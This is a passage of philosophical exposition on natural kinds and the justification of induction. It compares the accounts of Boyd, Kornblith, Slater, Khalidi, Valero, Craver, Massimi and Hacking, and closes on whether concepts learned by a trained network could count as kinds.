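A more cautious explorer, who assumed that all traits were variable, would need to see 28 birds in a row with blue feet to become as confident as this. In a world of kinds, most of those observations are unnecessary, and making them could kill someone learning which mushrooms are poisonous. But if all traits were variable, someone who always expected the second bird to match the first would be right only 67% of the time. The habit and the sample size are the same in both worlds, so whether the habit is reliable depends only on the world.

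The learner also has to project the right traits. If the first mallard the explorer sees is a male, the next will probably have webbed feet too, but it may be a female with a brown head. Nisbett and colleagues argue that, at least in some contexts, people realise they need larger samples when the things in question vary a lot. Kornblith's account needs this ability, since he defends generalising from a few cases only when the learner is sensitive to which traits are uniform in a population.

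Pust (1996), in *Induction, Focused Sampling and the Law of Small Numbers*, objects that this is no longer induction from a small sample. If I know that either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do, and I see one conduct, I can deduce that they all do. The induction happened earlier, when I learned that elements are uniform in this way, and it may have required a lot of evidence. Pust adds that Billman's model does not support the claim that small samples are reliable grounds for generalising.

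Pust is right that one bird is such strong evidence only because of what the explorer assumes about species. This weakens the claim that small samples are informative by themselves more than it weakens the claim that learners can rely on them. A child can rely on a small sample without knowing or ever having inferred that species are uniform, as long as the child's mind works as if they were. If the assumption holds for only 90% of traits, the conclusion is uncertain, so the inference is not strictly a deduction.

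It is harder to tell how much of people's actual success with small samples is due to natural kinds. Fiedler (2024) explains in *The (Sometimes Misguided) Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* how a small sample can be more informative than a large one because of how it was collected. For example, people may stop looking early when the evidence is clear, so their small samples tend to come from the easy cases. This would happen whether or not there were natural kinds.

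### Is the argument circular?

David Hume asked why we should expect induction to keep working. Its past success is a reason to trust it in future only if we already trust induction. Sankey (1997) points out in *Induction and Natural Kinds* that Kornblith takes the reliability of induction as given and concludes that there must be natural kinds, since they would explain it. Kornblith does not try to answer Hume, and a sceptic will not grant that induction is reliable.

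Sankey argues in the other direction. He holds that there are natural kinds whose members all share certain properties, which makes it rational to predict that unobserved members have them too. But he believes in kinds because they best explain the success of science, and this inference also goes beyond its evidence. The philosopher Stathis Psillos therefore accused him of using one uncertain form of inference to justify another.

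Sankey replied in 1997 that inferring an explanation is different from generalising from instances, so generalisation was not being used to support itself, though he left open whether there was a deeper circle. He later adopted David Papineau's distinction between premise-circular arguments, which include their conclusion among their premises, and rule-circular arguments, which use the rule of inference they defend. Sankey's argument is at worst rule-circular. That is a lesser fault, but some terrible rules can be defended in the same way. For example, someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far can observe that this policy has nearly always failed, and use the policy to conclude that it will succeed next time.

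In his most recent reply, Sankey argues that kinds justify induction and that inference to the best explanation is only how we discover this. He relies on *reliabilism*, the view that a way of forming beliefs is justified if it is reliable, even if the person using it can't show that it is. Kinds made people's predictions reliable long before any philosopher argued for them, much as people could see before anyone understood optics.

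This account explains what justifies a learner if reliabilism is true and there are kinds. It will not persuade someone who doubts either, and Bassford argues in *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction* that solutions of this sort fail. It also leaves a practical difficulty that Psillos raised. Sankey had said that good inductions project essential properties and bad ones project accidental properties, but this does not help us choose between two predictions unless we have an independent way to tell which properties are essential.

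### Essences or clusters

Sankey accepts Kornblith's view that kinds ground induction but not his view of what kinds are. He thinks homeostasis is a metaphor from living things that does not extend easily to things like electrons. He prefers Brian Ellis's theory, on which all members of a kind share essential properties. These are causal powers, such as an electron's power to repel other electrons, and anything that lacked them would not belong to the kind. If kinds have such essences, the next member of a kind is certain to have these powers, whereas a cluster of properties allows exceptions.

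The guarantee covers fewer cases than it seems to. Sankey's example is that all platypuses have webbed feet, but he grants that a platypus born without them would still be a platypus. He suggests the essence might instead be a genetic code that the feet depend on. But members of a species also vary genetically, and biologists do not generally think species have such essences. Ellis himself treats biological kinds as clusters of much narrower kinds, and Sankey allows that the two theories might be combined.

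Sankey also retreated from the idea that all good induction depends on kinds. In 1997 he suggested that we can predict what cars will do only because of facts about what they are made of. Stepping in front of a moving car is dangerous for the same reason as stepping in front of a charging buffalo, since both have a large mass and move fast. In the later paper he concedes that some sound inductions seem not to involve kinds. If a potted plant has thrived after each watering, its owner can expect it to thrive after the next one without classifying it. He now claims to explain only a large class of inductions.

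One Aristotelian objection is that Kornblith's belief in real kinds does not fit his materialism. He holds that everything is made of matter but that the kinds of biology and psychology are not simply physical kinds. According to the objection, if their matter is not what makes all mallards one real kind, he needs something like Aristotle's notion of *form*, the organisation that makes a thing the sort of thing it is. A follower of Boyd could answer that interbreeding, inheritance and selection unify the kind, and that these processes consist of material events even though they have no name in physics. Whether that explains enough depends on what kinds ultimately are, but the prediction about the next duck's feet depends only on those processes continuing, which both sides accept.

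### What any learner needs

Goodman's riddle shows that a learner needs a bias towards some groupings, since without one it would have no reason to make one prediction rather than another. On Kornblith's account, a good bias has to fit the causes at work where the learner uses it. Evolution may have given humans their bias, but the calculation about the blue-footed birds would be the same for a learner that had acquired it another way.

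Because a bias has to fit the learner's environment, one that works well in one place can fail in another. People's essentialism, for example, works when they reason about rabbits but fails when they reason about castes. The learner doesn't need to be able to tell where its bias works, or to defend it. A four-year-old who expects a rabbit to hop can't solve Hume's problem of induction and doesn't need to. But parents who want to know whether to rely on the child's predictions need their own evidence that the bias fits.

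## Accounts of kinds that do without sustaining mechanisms

Boyd and Kornblith both attribute good predictions to the causes that keep properties together. Several other philosophers agree that some groupings suit induction because of how the world is, but deny that this requires a sustaining mechanism. If they are right, people could have good reason to project a new concept without knowing what keeps its properties together, and even if nothing does.

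### Electrons and accountants

All electrons have the same mass, charge and spin, so physicists who have measured these properties in some electrons can predict them in the rest. As far as anyone knows, no process keeps the three properties together. *NK≠HPC* (Magnus, 2014) points out that the electron's mass is just a number in the standard model, the basic theory of particle physics, and that no underlying causes maintain it. Electrons are therefore not an HPC kind, but Magnus thinks it would be absurd to deny that they are a natural kind.

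Causes also hold together many clusters that hardly anyone would call natural kinds. Magnus borrows an example from the philosopher Dominic Murphy, in which chartered accountants share various properties because they all passed certain exams. Some philosophers might accept accountants as a natural kind, but Magnus replies that we could always find a more trivial cluster that a cause holds together. If all such clusters counted, the idea of a natural kind would be useless.

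Magnus concludes that philosophers have confused two questions. The first is what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories. Magnus answers that natural kinds are the categories that a successful science of some domain can't do without. The second is what in the world makes a particular category indispensable in this way. For mallards it is a sustaining mechanism, but for electrons it must be something else.

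Boyd could accept nearly all of this. In 1999 he called HPC kinds only "a class of natural kinds", and his 2021 paper allowed for kinds that no single mechanism holds together. Magnus's argument counts against the broader view, which other philosophers read into Boyd, that natural kinds simply are HPC kinds. Trivial clusters are also less of a problem for Boyd's full definition than for the short version Magnus discusses, because the full definition requires a cluster and its mechanisms to have important effects.

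A new concept would meet Magnus's standard if a science did worse without it. Doctors could test the blood pattern from the earlier example by comparing how well they predict recovery with and without it, even if they did not know what produces the pattern. But they would also have to try familiar measurements in its place, since the pattern is not indispensable if one of them predicts recovery just as well.

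### Slater's stable clusters

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that even biological kinds can do without sustaining mechanisms. This opposes a reply that a follower of Boyd might make, that electrons are a special case and kinds outside fundamental physics need mechanisms. Mechanisms were meant to make a cluster of properties stable, and Slater proposes to define kinds by the stability itself, however it comes about.

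He first argues that a mechanism is not enough. Suppose a guest room has a thermostat that sometimes shorts out because of bad wiring. The thermostat is a clear case of a homeostatic mechanism, but the guests can't count on a warm room. The owner could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then the temperature would depend on how reliable the robot was. The guests care whether the room will stay warm, and they can't tell that just from knowing it has a thermostat.

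Slater also argues that a cluster can be stable without a mechanism. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot be keeping them alike. They are alike because they inherited the same traits and little has happened since to change them. The word "homeostasis" suggests a process that would pull them back together if they started to diverge, but they have no such process.

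Natural selection can even work against a cluster. If birds with very short or very long beaks survive better than those in between, the species may eventually split in two. But this takes many generations, and in the meantime conservationists can still make good predictions about the birds.

Slater has a *cliquish* stability in mind. He imagines five friends, Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim, who go everywhere together. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can infer that Sarah and Tim are probably there too, though all five may soon leave. Likewise, the members of a kind need not keep their properties for long. A protein loses many of its properties when it gets too hot, but while it has some of them, it probably has the others.

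Slater's definition makes this more precise. Let φ be a cluster of properties, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller groups of properties from it. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many of these smaller groups and every relevant supposition *p*:

If *p* were true, then (φ₁ ⇒ φ) and (φ₂ ⇒ φ) and so on.

The arrow means that a thing with the properties on the left probably has the cluster on the right. Having the cluster requires having many of its properties, but not all of them. For example, a bird with a mallard's bill and feet probably has most of a mallard's other features, and this would still be true if the pond were colder or the bird had hatched a week later. The connections must also hold under several changes at once, such as a colder pond and a later hatching.

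Slater excludes suppositions that contradict the laws of nature or the connections themselves. Of the rest, he counts only those relevant to the field that uses the concept. He borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. They explain this by saying that the small band who first crossed from Siberia happened to include nobody with the gene for type B. A warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that, but this doesn't matter to an emergency room doctor, who needs the generalisation to hold whether the patient arrives sooner or later and whatever is in the drip.

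Boyd's best reply is that the fruit flies do have a mechanism, which is inheritance. Flies resemble their ancestors because cells copy genes, and copying is a causal process even if it works nothing like a thermostat. Slater thinks that counting inheritance as a mechanism makes the notion of a mechanism empty. Copying is inaccurate enough for species to evolve, so we would be using it to explain why clusters last but ignoring it whenever they change.

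But geneticists can measure how often copying goes wrong without first checking whether a species has kept its traits. They can use the error rate and what they know about selection to estimate how long the traits will last. So the reply is better than Slater allows, at least for biological kinds.

Boyd's and Slater's positions are closer than they first appear. Boyd could require a mechanism that is reliable enough for the field's purposes, and Slater says that HPC theory would then be converging on his own account. Slater grants that finding a mechanism may be an important part of working out whether a cluster is stable, and denies only that the mechanism belongs in the definition of a kind.

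For a new concept, Slater's test is easier than Boyd's in one way, because nobody has to find a mechanism or even suppose that there is one. It is still demanding, because the definition covers conditions that never held as well as those under which the properties were observed together. The cluster in the researcher's database, for instance, would not hold outside it. To show that the blood pattern is a stable cluster, doctors would have to look for it in other hospitals, with other laboratory equipment and in patients taking other drugs.

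### Khalidi's causal networks

Slater treats the properties in a cluster as equals. By contrast, in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi 2015), a few *core* properties of a kind cause the others, which Khalidi calls *derivative*.

Gold is his main example. Its core properties are an atomic number of 79 and a mass number within a narrow range, outside which the nucleus would decay too quickly. These cause other properties of the atom, such as its radius and the energy needed to remove an electron. When enough gold atoms come together under ordinary conditions, they produce gold's colour, its density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and its melting point of 1,337 kelvin. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, arrows lead from the core of a natural kind to many other properties, either directly or through intermediate ones.

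This explains why we can make predictions in several directions. A jeweller who identifies gold by its colour, shine and softness can predict its melting point, though none of these causes it, because all four properties are effects of the same core. On Khalidi's account, good inferences from one effect to another depend on such causal connections.

The core properties themselves may occur together for various reasons. Members of a species have their core properties partly because organisms reproduce, while the core properties of the most fundamental particles may occur together with no further explanation. Khalidi therefore drops both homeostasis and the requirement that a single mechanism produce the cluster, but he still requires the properties to have a causal structure.

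Khalidi defends this requirement with a story about a billionaire whose factory makes identical plastic widgets for no reason. Each one weighs exactly 1.123 kilograms and is 10.456 centimetres long. If we find an object with that weight and length, we can predict, probably correctly, that it is plastic. As long as the factory follows the blueprint, the widgets also seem to form a stable cluster in Slater's sense. But the length does not cause the weight, and having both does not lead to anything else, so Khalidi denies that widgets are a natural kind. Someone who studies them will find out what is in the blueprint, whereas chemists who study gold keep finding effects that were not part of their original description of it.

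Boyd could agree about the widgets, since they have no important effects. He could also say that his definition already covers gold, because it allows for clusters in which some properties cause the others, as Khalidi's core properties cause the derivative ones. Khalidi describes his account as very similar to Boyd's without the mechanism and the homeostasis. The main difference is that Khalidi says more about how causes are arranged within a kind and requires less of whatever brings the core together.

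Khalidi's standard is harder for a new concept to meet than Slater's. Even if doctors found that the forty blood measurements predicted recovery everywhere they looked, they would still need evidence that some of the measured properties, or something that produces them, cause the rest. If lowering one substance in the blood changed many of the other measurements, and changing those measurements had no effect on it, that substance would be a good candidate for part of the core.

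### Projectibility alone

Häggqvist (2005), in *Kinds, Projectibility and Explanation*, defends an account of natural kinds that does not appeal to causes. He calls it "bare projectibilism"; others call it "radical projectibilism". On this view, a grouping is natural if it supports good predictions, and we need not ask why it does. Häggqvist sees no reason why lacking a mechanism should make a kind any worse. If two groupings supported equally reliable predictions, one because of a mechanism and the other as a brute fact, someone who only wanted to make predictions would have no reason to prefer the first.

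The obvious difficulty is that almost any grouping supports some predictions. Jade is two different minerals, but both are hard and good for making tools. Even "things heavier than my head" allows a few inferences. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, responds by making naturalness a matter of degree. A kind is more natural the more projectible it is, and it is more projectible the more predictions it supports and the fewer exceptions they have. "Electron" supports relatively few generalisations, all without exceptions, while "tiger" supports a great many that do have exceptions. "Discovered on a Tuesday" supports few generalisations, and those have many exceptions.

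Valero argues that this improves on any theory that sorts groupings into natural and non-natural. The word "fish" once covered whales and starfish, and now it covers cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The newer category supports more predictions, but the old one supported some too, such as that a fish needs water to survive, and it was better than "wet creature". A theory with only two classes has to group the old category with either the newer one or "wet creature", so it misses one of these differences.

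Valero's view also covers patterns that are not clusters. Valero describes a variation by the philosopher Manolo Martínez on Slater's group of friends, in which Peg, Quinn and Ralph are in a love triangle. Suppose that on a given day the mall is equally likely to contain none of them, Peg and Quinn, Peg and Ralph, or Quinn and Ralph. Seeing Peg doesn't help us predict whether Quinn is there, because Quinn is there on half the days when Peg is and half the days when Peg is not. But if we see both Peg and Quinn, we can be certain that Ralph is absent, even though the three are not a clique, since they never all appear together. Martínez thinks that some biological kinds depend on genes that interact in this way. Valero's theory allows for these kinds, which Slater's would seem to exclude.

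Tennessine, the element with 117 protons, is a harder case for Valero. The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer noted that scientists had made only six atoms of it, each lasting less than a second, and argued that an element can therefore be a natural kind without supporting many inductions. Valero answers that people's ignorance of tennessine does not make it less projectible. Researchers have used models to predict that it would melt between 350 and 550 °C and have a density of 7.1 to 7.3 grams per cubic centimetre.

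This is a fair answer to Spencer, but it also supports Boyd. The researchers could make these predictions because they had theories, developed by studying other elements, about how an atom's structure affects its behaviour. Nobody could have predicted a melting point by generalising from six atoms that decayed almost at once.

Boyd would also object that projectibilism leaves Goodman's question unanswered. If being natural just means being projectible, then calling green things a more natural grouping than grue things only repeats that green is more projectible, which is the fact that needs explaining. Häggqvist can reply that some facts have no explanation, and he may be right about the electron. But most concepts are not about fundamental particles, and their projectibility can usually be explained.

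Valero's standard is the easiest for a new concept to meet. He holds that a kind can be projectible whether or not anyone makes projections with it, so the lack of a history is no obstacle. The blood pattern would be natural to the extent that it supported many predictions with few exceptions. But those predictions include ones about patients nobody has seen yet, so a perfect record so far, which grue also has, does not show how natural the pattern is.

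### Males, females and other differences within a kind

All of these theories have trouble with kinds whose members differ in regular ways. In 2005 the philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen argued that Boyd's account is suited to explaining why the members of a species are alike, but that biologists also want to explain why they differ. For example, a species can keep two very different sexes for millions of years, and the difference between them is as stable as any trait they share.

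Magnus made a similar point in a 2012 book, using a deep-sea anglerfish called *Linophryne arborifera*. The males are much smaller than the females and attach themselves to the females' bodies, and people long mistook them for parasites. Someone who had seen only a female could predict very little about what a male looks like. Magnus concluded that if biologists cared only about projectible predicates, they would have no use for this species as a category. In his view, biologists recognise the species because its members share a causal history, which helps to explain what they are like.

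Boyd anticipated the problem in his 1999 essay, where he allowed the properties in a cluster to be conditional, such as having a green head if male. A female mallard also has this property, because she would have a green head if she were male. The two sexes can therefore share a set of conditional properties even though they look different.

Shared conditional properties are not enough to make a kind, because any two things share some. Ducks and copper wires both have the property of quacking if a duck and conducting electricity if a copper wire. The mallard's conditional properties are different because a common process produces them. A drake passes on genes to his brown daughters as well as to his green-headed sons. This mechanism distinguishes mallards from arbitrary groupings, which the cluster of properties cannot do by itself. The polymorphism objection therefore supports the appeal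 to mechanisms at least as much as it threatens it.

Valero argues that male and female anglerfish share more than Magnus suggests, including a habitat, some anatomical features and their ancestry. Shared ancestry supports inferences about the past, such as how closely anglerfish are related to another species. Khalidi allows for kinds that scientists define mainly by their history, such as meteorites. In his diagrams, many arrows lead to these kinds rather than away from them. Slater's theory fits anglerfish less easily, because each sex forms a much tighter clique than the species does.

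Similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a new concept picks out a kind, whether or not its members look alike. A system that grouped male and female anglerfish together might seem mistaken, just as the biologists who first did so might have. Someone defending the grouping would have to show what connects the two, such as a common ancestry or a process that produces both forms.

### What a mechanism adds

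In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire concedes to Slater that projectibility requires only a stable cluster, whatever produces it. But people also use kinds to explain and classify things, and he argues that this requires knowing how the causes are arranged.

We can begin to explain why a certain plastic can't be turned into a gas by saying that it is a polymer, since polymers consist of very long molecules, which break up before they get hot enough to evaporate. Major depression is a worse explanation of a patient's suicidal thoughts. According to one model that Lemeire discusses, either a depressed mood or feelings of guilt can produce them, and we can't tell from the diagnosis which did so in this patient. This would still be true if the symptoms clustered so tightly that every patient with depression had exactly the same ones.

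To see how causes matter for classification, suppose half of a clinic's patients have a property A, which defines a disease, and doctors can test for three other properties, B, C and D. Where one property causes another, the effect is 90% likely if the cause is present and 10% likely if it is absent. If a patient has C and D but lacks B, how likely is the patient to have A?

Suppose B is absent but C and D are present. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, the probability of A is 10%. The absence of B makes A unlikely, and C and D provide no further evidence about A because A could have affected them only through B. If A instead causes B, C and D directly, the probability is 90%, because C and D are then independent evidence of A and together outweigh the absence of B.

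Lemeire argues that cluster theories cannot make sense of such judgments because they have no place for absent properties. This seems hasty, since the two arrangements would produce different statistics, and someone with enough records could work out both answers without thinking about causes. Slater could simply add absences to his definition.

But doctors cannot always tell from such records which way the causes run. If D caused C, C caused B and B caused A, and half of the patients had D, every combination of properties would be exactly as common as in the original chain. If doctors then introduced a drug that removes B, the proportion of patients with C would fall from 50% to 10% in the original chain and A would be unaffected, while in the reversed chain A would fall to 10% and C would be unaffected. Doctors who knew only that the four properties formed a cluster could not predict which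 would happen.

Slater's definition covers the drug if the drug is relevant to medicine, because the connections in a stable cluster have to hold under relevant suppositions. But the definition doesn't show how to recognise stability before anyone has tried the drug. Someone who knows the mechanism can often say in advance which changes will break the pattern. If a failing liver produces the blood markers, a new brand of test tube should make no difference, but a drug that affects the liver might.

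In a later paper, *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, Slater describes a similar trade-off. The more scientific categories a theory of natural kinds covers, the less it tends to explain why any of them works. He suggests that philosophers stop trying to cover every useful category and concentrate on those that support many inductions. Chemists need to distinguish high-purity solvents from ordinary ones, for instance, but that does not make "high-purity solvent" a natural kind.

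The electron shows that a concept can be excellent for induction even when no mechanism keeps its properties together. Physicists trust the concept because they have tested electrons in stars, wires and particle accelerators, under far more varied conditions than a doctor or a chemist usually meets, and because they have a theory that predicts how electrons will behave in new conditions. This is stronger evidence than the properties merely having gone together so far. A concept with neither a known mechanism nor that range of tests may still be a good one, but nobody could yet say where it will stop working.

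## Whether kinds depend on human practice and purposes

Knowing the mechanism behind a cluster often helps people predict where a concept will stop working. But first they have to decide what counts as the mechanism, and several philosophers argue that this decision depends on what people want to know. If they are right, human interests matter even in theories that explain induction by causes. This could be a problem for a concept that no human has ever used, because there may be no human interest behind it.

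### Craver on choosing a mechanism

Carl Craver made this argument against Boyd's account in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009). He holds that convention unavoidably plays some part when we decide which mechanism defines a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Diseases show why the choice of mechanism matters. Some people catch HIV through sex and others through shared needles, but the virus then damages the immune system in the same way. Someone planning prevention has reason to separate these cases, since clean needles prevent only the second, while a doctor choosing drugs has reason to treat them alike. Syphilis, by contrast, starts with the same infection but can, many years later, damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another. The causal facts are the same for everybody, but they include several mechanisms,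 and we get different kinds depending on which mechanism we classify by. According to *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog essay on the dispute, Craver accepts all of these kinds and chooses between them based on our purposes when they conflict.

Whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on how much detail we include in describing them. No two livers fail in exactly the same way. If doctors described each failure completely, every patient would have a different mechanism, and nothing learned from one would apply to the next. If they described it only as "an organ stops working", liver failure and kidney failure would be the same thing. Craver argues that we can't choose the level of detail just by ignoring differences that have no effects, because any difference we can detect has some effect. He adds that when we call an effect too small to matter, we mean that it doesn't matter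 to us.

It is also unclear where a mechanism ends. A mallard's feathers keep out water partly because the bird coats them with oil from a gland near its tail. The mechanism presumably includes the gland, but does it include the food from which the bird makes the oil, or the pond where it finds the food? Craver thinks a mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon we want to explain, so we have to pick the phenomenon before we can say where the mechanism ends.

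Craver also objects to Boyd's requirement that a kind have important effects, because an effect is important only if it matters to someone. But without that requirement, the trivial clusters that worried Magnus would count as kinds.

Psychologists and philosophers have disputed whether human concepts are a natural kind. Edouard Machery argues that they are three separate kinds instead of one: prototypes, which summarise what members of a category are typically like; exemplars, which are memories of particular members; and theories, which explain why the members are as they are. He wants psychologists to stop using the word "concept". Daniel Weiskopf replies that all three can combine to form thoughts and that people store all three in long-term memory. Machery agrees, but says that the rules for storing and retrieving them probably differ.

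Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, explains why Weiskopf and Machery disagree about whether concepts are a kind. Weiskopf accepts similarities described in broad terms, while Machery insists on similarities in detail. Both can appeal to Boyd's account, which requires many shared properties and a common mechanism but does not specify how many properties or how finely to describe the mechanism. Taylor does not take this as a reason to reject the account, which he thinks was never suited to deciding such cases. He recommends looking at the predictions and explanations that psychologists give, and concludes from them that the question has no determinate answer.

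### Whether it helps to drop mechanisms

Khalidi defines kinds using diagrams called causal graphs instead of mechanisms. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026), a paper about language models, cites Onishi and Serpico (2022) for the finding that the problem Craver raises for mechanisms also affects causal graphs.

A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose that property A produces an effect only in combination with B or with C. In a causal diagram, we could draw a single node, "A with either B or C", with an arrow to the effect, or two nodes, "A with B" and "A with C", each with its own arrow. Both diagrams describe the same causes, but the first contains one candidate for a kind and the second contains two. The rules for drawing such diagrams also don't determine whether gold at 20 °C and gold at 21 °C should share a node.

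Khalidi's distinction between core and derivative properties does not remove the choice. Uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so all the properties of the new thorium atom are effects of something earlier. If that made them all derivative, thorium-234 would not be a kind. Khalidi can answer that the number of protons in a thorium atom causes its chemical behaviour, wherever the protons came from. That seems right, but it assumes that we want to explain how thorium behaves, not how it formed.

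Slater's theory avoids causes altogether, but he openly makes stability relative to the concerns of a field. His theory also has trouble with properties that nobody knew about when the kind was defined. In 2013 biologists reported that the nymphs, or young, of a jumping insect called a planthopper have tiny gears on their hind legs that make both legs push off together. Anyone who found these gears in one nymph would expect them in other nymphs of its species, because such an intricate structure must have a cause that the others share. A stable cluster of *known* properties does not by itself support that prediction. Slater could say that biologists have learned from many earlier discoveries that members of a species share their complex organs. This would be an induction about which inductions work, but explaining why it works again requires an appeal to inheritance and development.

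So dropping mechanisms makes some good predictions harder to explain and does not get rid of the interests.

### Massimi on kinds with a history

Craver gives human purposes a role in drawing boundaries. Michela Massimi goes further and makes human history part of what a natural kind is. Her view developed out of a criticism of Boyd. In *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism* (2014), she objects that more than one causal structure can produce the same cluster of properties, as the two sets of blood-marker records showed. She also thinks that Boyd's account makes it hard to exclude invented kinds, because it ties kinds to the needs of a discipline.

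Massimi's example is *Brontosaurus*, the name the palaeontologist O. C. Marsh gave to a skeleton in the late 1870s. On the view she follows, the skeleton belonged to *Apatosaurus*, a dinosaur that already had a name. The name *Brontosaurus* became famous through films, children's books and a US postage stamp. Massimi suggests that if a disciplinary matrix could include cinema as well as zoology, *Brontosaurus* would meet its needs and count as a kind, although it would be no use for induction.

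Boyd has a good answer to this. His accommodation condition requires that the term help people identify causally sustained generalisations, and a film can succeed without meeting this condition. Including the extra dinosaur would not improve the predictions made with a matrix that combined cinema with zoology. Some palaeontologists have since argued that *Brontosaurus* was a separate genus after all. Whether or not they are right, they base their case on a more detailed comparison of the skeletons, not on the stamp.

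Massimi proposed in 2014 that natural kinds are fairly stable clusters of observable properties that people have conceptualised in a way that makes experience of nature possible for them. In her later book *Perspectival Realism*, she defines kinds as "historically identified and open-ended groupings of modally robust phenomena". The phenomena must show lawlike dependencies and support inferences about what would happen in other conditions. Examples of phenomena include melting and the pattern of light that an element gives off. These are modally robust because people can work out how they would change, for example what would happen to sodium's light in a weak magnetic field.

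On this view, a kind is a grouping that different communities have produced through their work, each with its own methods and evidence, rather than something people find by listing its members' properties. To identify *Linnaea borealis*, a small mountain flower, botanists compare the shapes of stems and leaves, geographers map where the plant grows, chemists study its compounds, and local people may know whether it is poisonous or useful as a medicine. Massimi thinks Quine's appeal to natural selection leaves out this work. Evolution may help explain why people can tell an edible brown mushroom from a poisonous one, but not how mycologists arrived at the 14,695 accepted names in the University of Oslo's Nordic herbarium.

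Massimi distinguishes the causal history of things from the history of people learning to recognise them. Gold formed in stars, but she holds that the history of people learning to recognise it is just as important to its being a natural kind as its causal history.

If she is right, a grouping that a system formed last week could not yet be a natural kind, unless forming it counts as identifying it historically. But she leaves some room for novelty. Kinds are open-ended in her definition, and she mentions that AI techniques help chemists tell apart isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. She also places engineered kinds on a continuum with familiar natural ones.

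But Massimi's definition requires both lawlike dependencies and a history of how people came to group things, and only the dependencies explain why predictions succeed. Suppose every record and memory of how chemists came to group sodium salts disappeared, and new investigators then grouped the salts the same way. The salts would turn flames yellow just as reliably, because the lawlike dependencies would remain. Massimi could fairly answer that the new investigators would have little idea how far to trust the grouping, because the lost history contained the tests. That makes history important as evidence, which is a smaller role than she gives it.

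### Hacking on kinds of people

Boyd had attributed to Ian Hacking the claim that people, not nature, put things into families. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) answered that he had mentioned this thesis without asserting it. He himself conjectured that a great many words of this sort pick out social groupings. He called Boyd's theory of clusters the best recent contribution to the doctrine of natural kinds, but resisted extending it to kinds of people.

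Hacking's reason is that people, unlike mallards, change in response to being classified. When doctors introduce a diagnosis such as multiple personality, some of those who receive it come to see themselves and behave as it describes. Their behaviour then leads others to revise the description, and the revised description affects the next patients.

Boyd did not dispute that this happens. He held that classification is "metaphysically innocent", which means it affects things only through ordinary causes. A diagnosis changes a patient because the patient hears it, or because relatives and doctors treat the patient differently. Today's historians therefore cannot alter what medieval peasants were like by reclassifying them. Boyd also thought it implausible that the effects of classification were so pervasive and obscure that nobody could generalise about, say, unemployment and wages.

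In Boyd's view, the more people use a concept for induction or explanation, the more its definition has to fit the world rather than convention. "Gene" should therefore have few conventional elements in its definition, while "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. Legal marriage in New York State mixes the two, since it involves consent, which psychologists can study, and rules about who may perform the ceremony. Hacking accepted that the category "fish fork" presumably also affects the dining habits of the rich and the makers of silverware through ordinary causes, but asked "so what?" He thought the kinds we apply to people matter mainly for how we live with them, and little for induction or explanation.

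Boyd's principle answers the worry that classification might make social facts unreal. In *Cognitive Ontology*, Khalidi likewise defends realism about mental kinds that depend on our minds and our ideas about ourselves. But Hacking's loop still makes it hard in practice to know what a concept tracks. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate and 20% at a higher one, and that a system marks some borrowers as risky entirely at random. If the lender charges the marked borrowers the higher rate, 20% of them will default, and 10% of the others will. Judging by the records, the system will seem to have found a real difference between people. A second lender that charges everyone the ordinary rate would find no difference between the marked borrowers and the others.

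The mechanism that sustains the first lender's cluster is the lender's own pricing, rather than anything in the borrowers. Predictions made with the concept will succeed as long as the lender keeps using it.

### What interests can and cannot decide

Realists can accept much of what Craver says. Boyd already held that a kind is natural relative to a discipline, so he did not need to show that nature determines a single correct list of kinds. The realist claims that "Interests select the projective claim, not its truth," as Reynolds puts it, meaning that the answers to our questions depend on the world, even though our interests determine which questions we ask.

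Suppose a disease has two equally common forms. Drug X cures 80% of patients with the first form and 40% of those with the second, while drug Y cures 50% of both. Doctors who treat the disease as one kind will give everyone X and cure 60%. Doctors who distinguish the forms will give X for the first and Y for the second, and cure 65%. If patients with either form stay in hospital for a week, though, a manager planning the number of beds has no reason to distinguish them. So whether to divide the disease depends on one's purpose. But one's purpose doesn't change the cure rates, and a doctor who divided patients by eye colour would cure no more of them than one who gave everyone X.

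This reply works only if people fix the purpose before they see the results. Otherwise someone whose predictions failed could always say that the concept was meant for something else. Reynolds therefore requires investigators to declare in advance the target, the task, the changes in conditions and what would count as failure. If the predictions then fail, the investigators have to revise or abandon the claim.

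Some kinds that depend on interests are also better than others. In Japan, Echizen crab and Matsuba crab differ greatly in price and taste, but they belong to the same species and are named for where the boats land them. The distinction is useful to restaurants and hardly anyone else, whereas the species is useful to ecologists, fishermen and geneticists. People who say the difference between the crabs isn't real usually mean roughly that few people have a use for it. They can still accept that the crabs came ashore in different places.

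Craver doubted that Boyd's account could objectively settle disagreements among scientists about which kinds to recognise. The dispute between Machery and Weiskopf suggests that he was right in this respect, at least when the account is used alone. But someone who wants to know whether to rely on a prediction doesn't need to settle such disagreements, because they have already chosen their question.

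### Whose practice counts

If every kind is relative to some practice, as Boyd held, then a learned concept needs a practice to belong to. Boyd wrote about disciplines whose members are people and whose methods took a long time to develop, but it is an open question whether a disciplinary matrix must have those features.

The strictest answer is that the practice must be human. This fits Massimi's emphasis on communities of inquirers and the wording of Boyd's conditions, which concern what members of a discipline say. One could add that only people have the purposes that determine how finely to divide things. But people can supply a purpose without using the concept. For example, when engineers train a network to predict recovery from blood tests, they decide which errors count and let the network group the patients.

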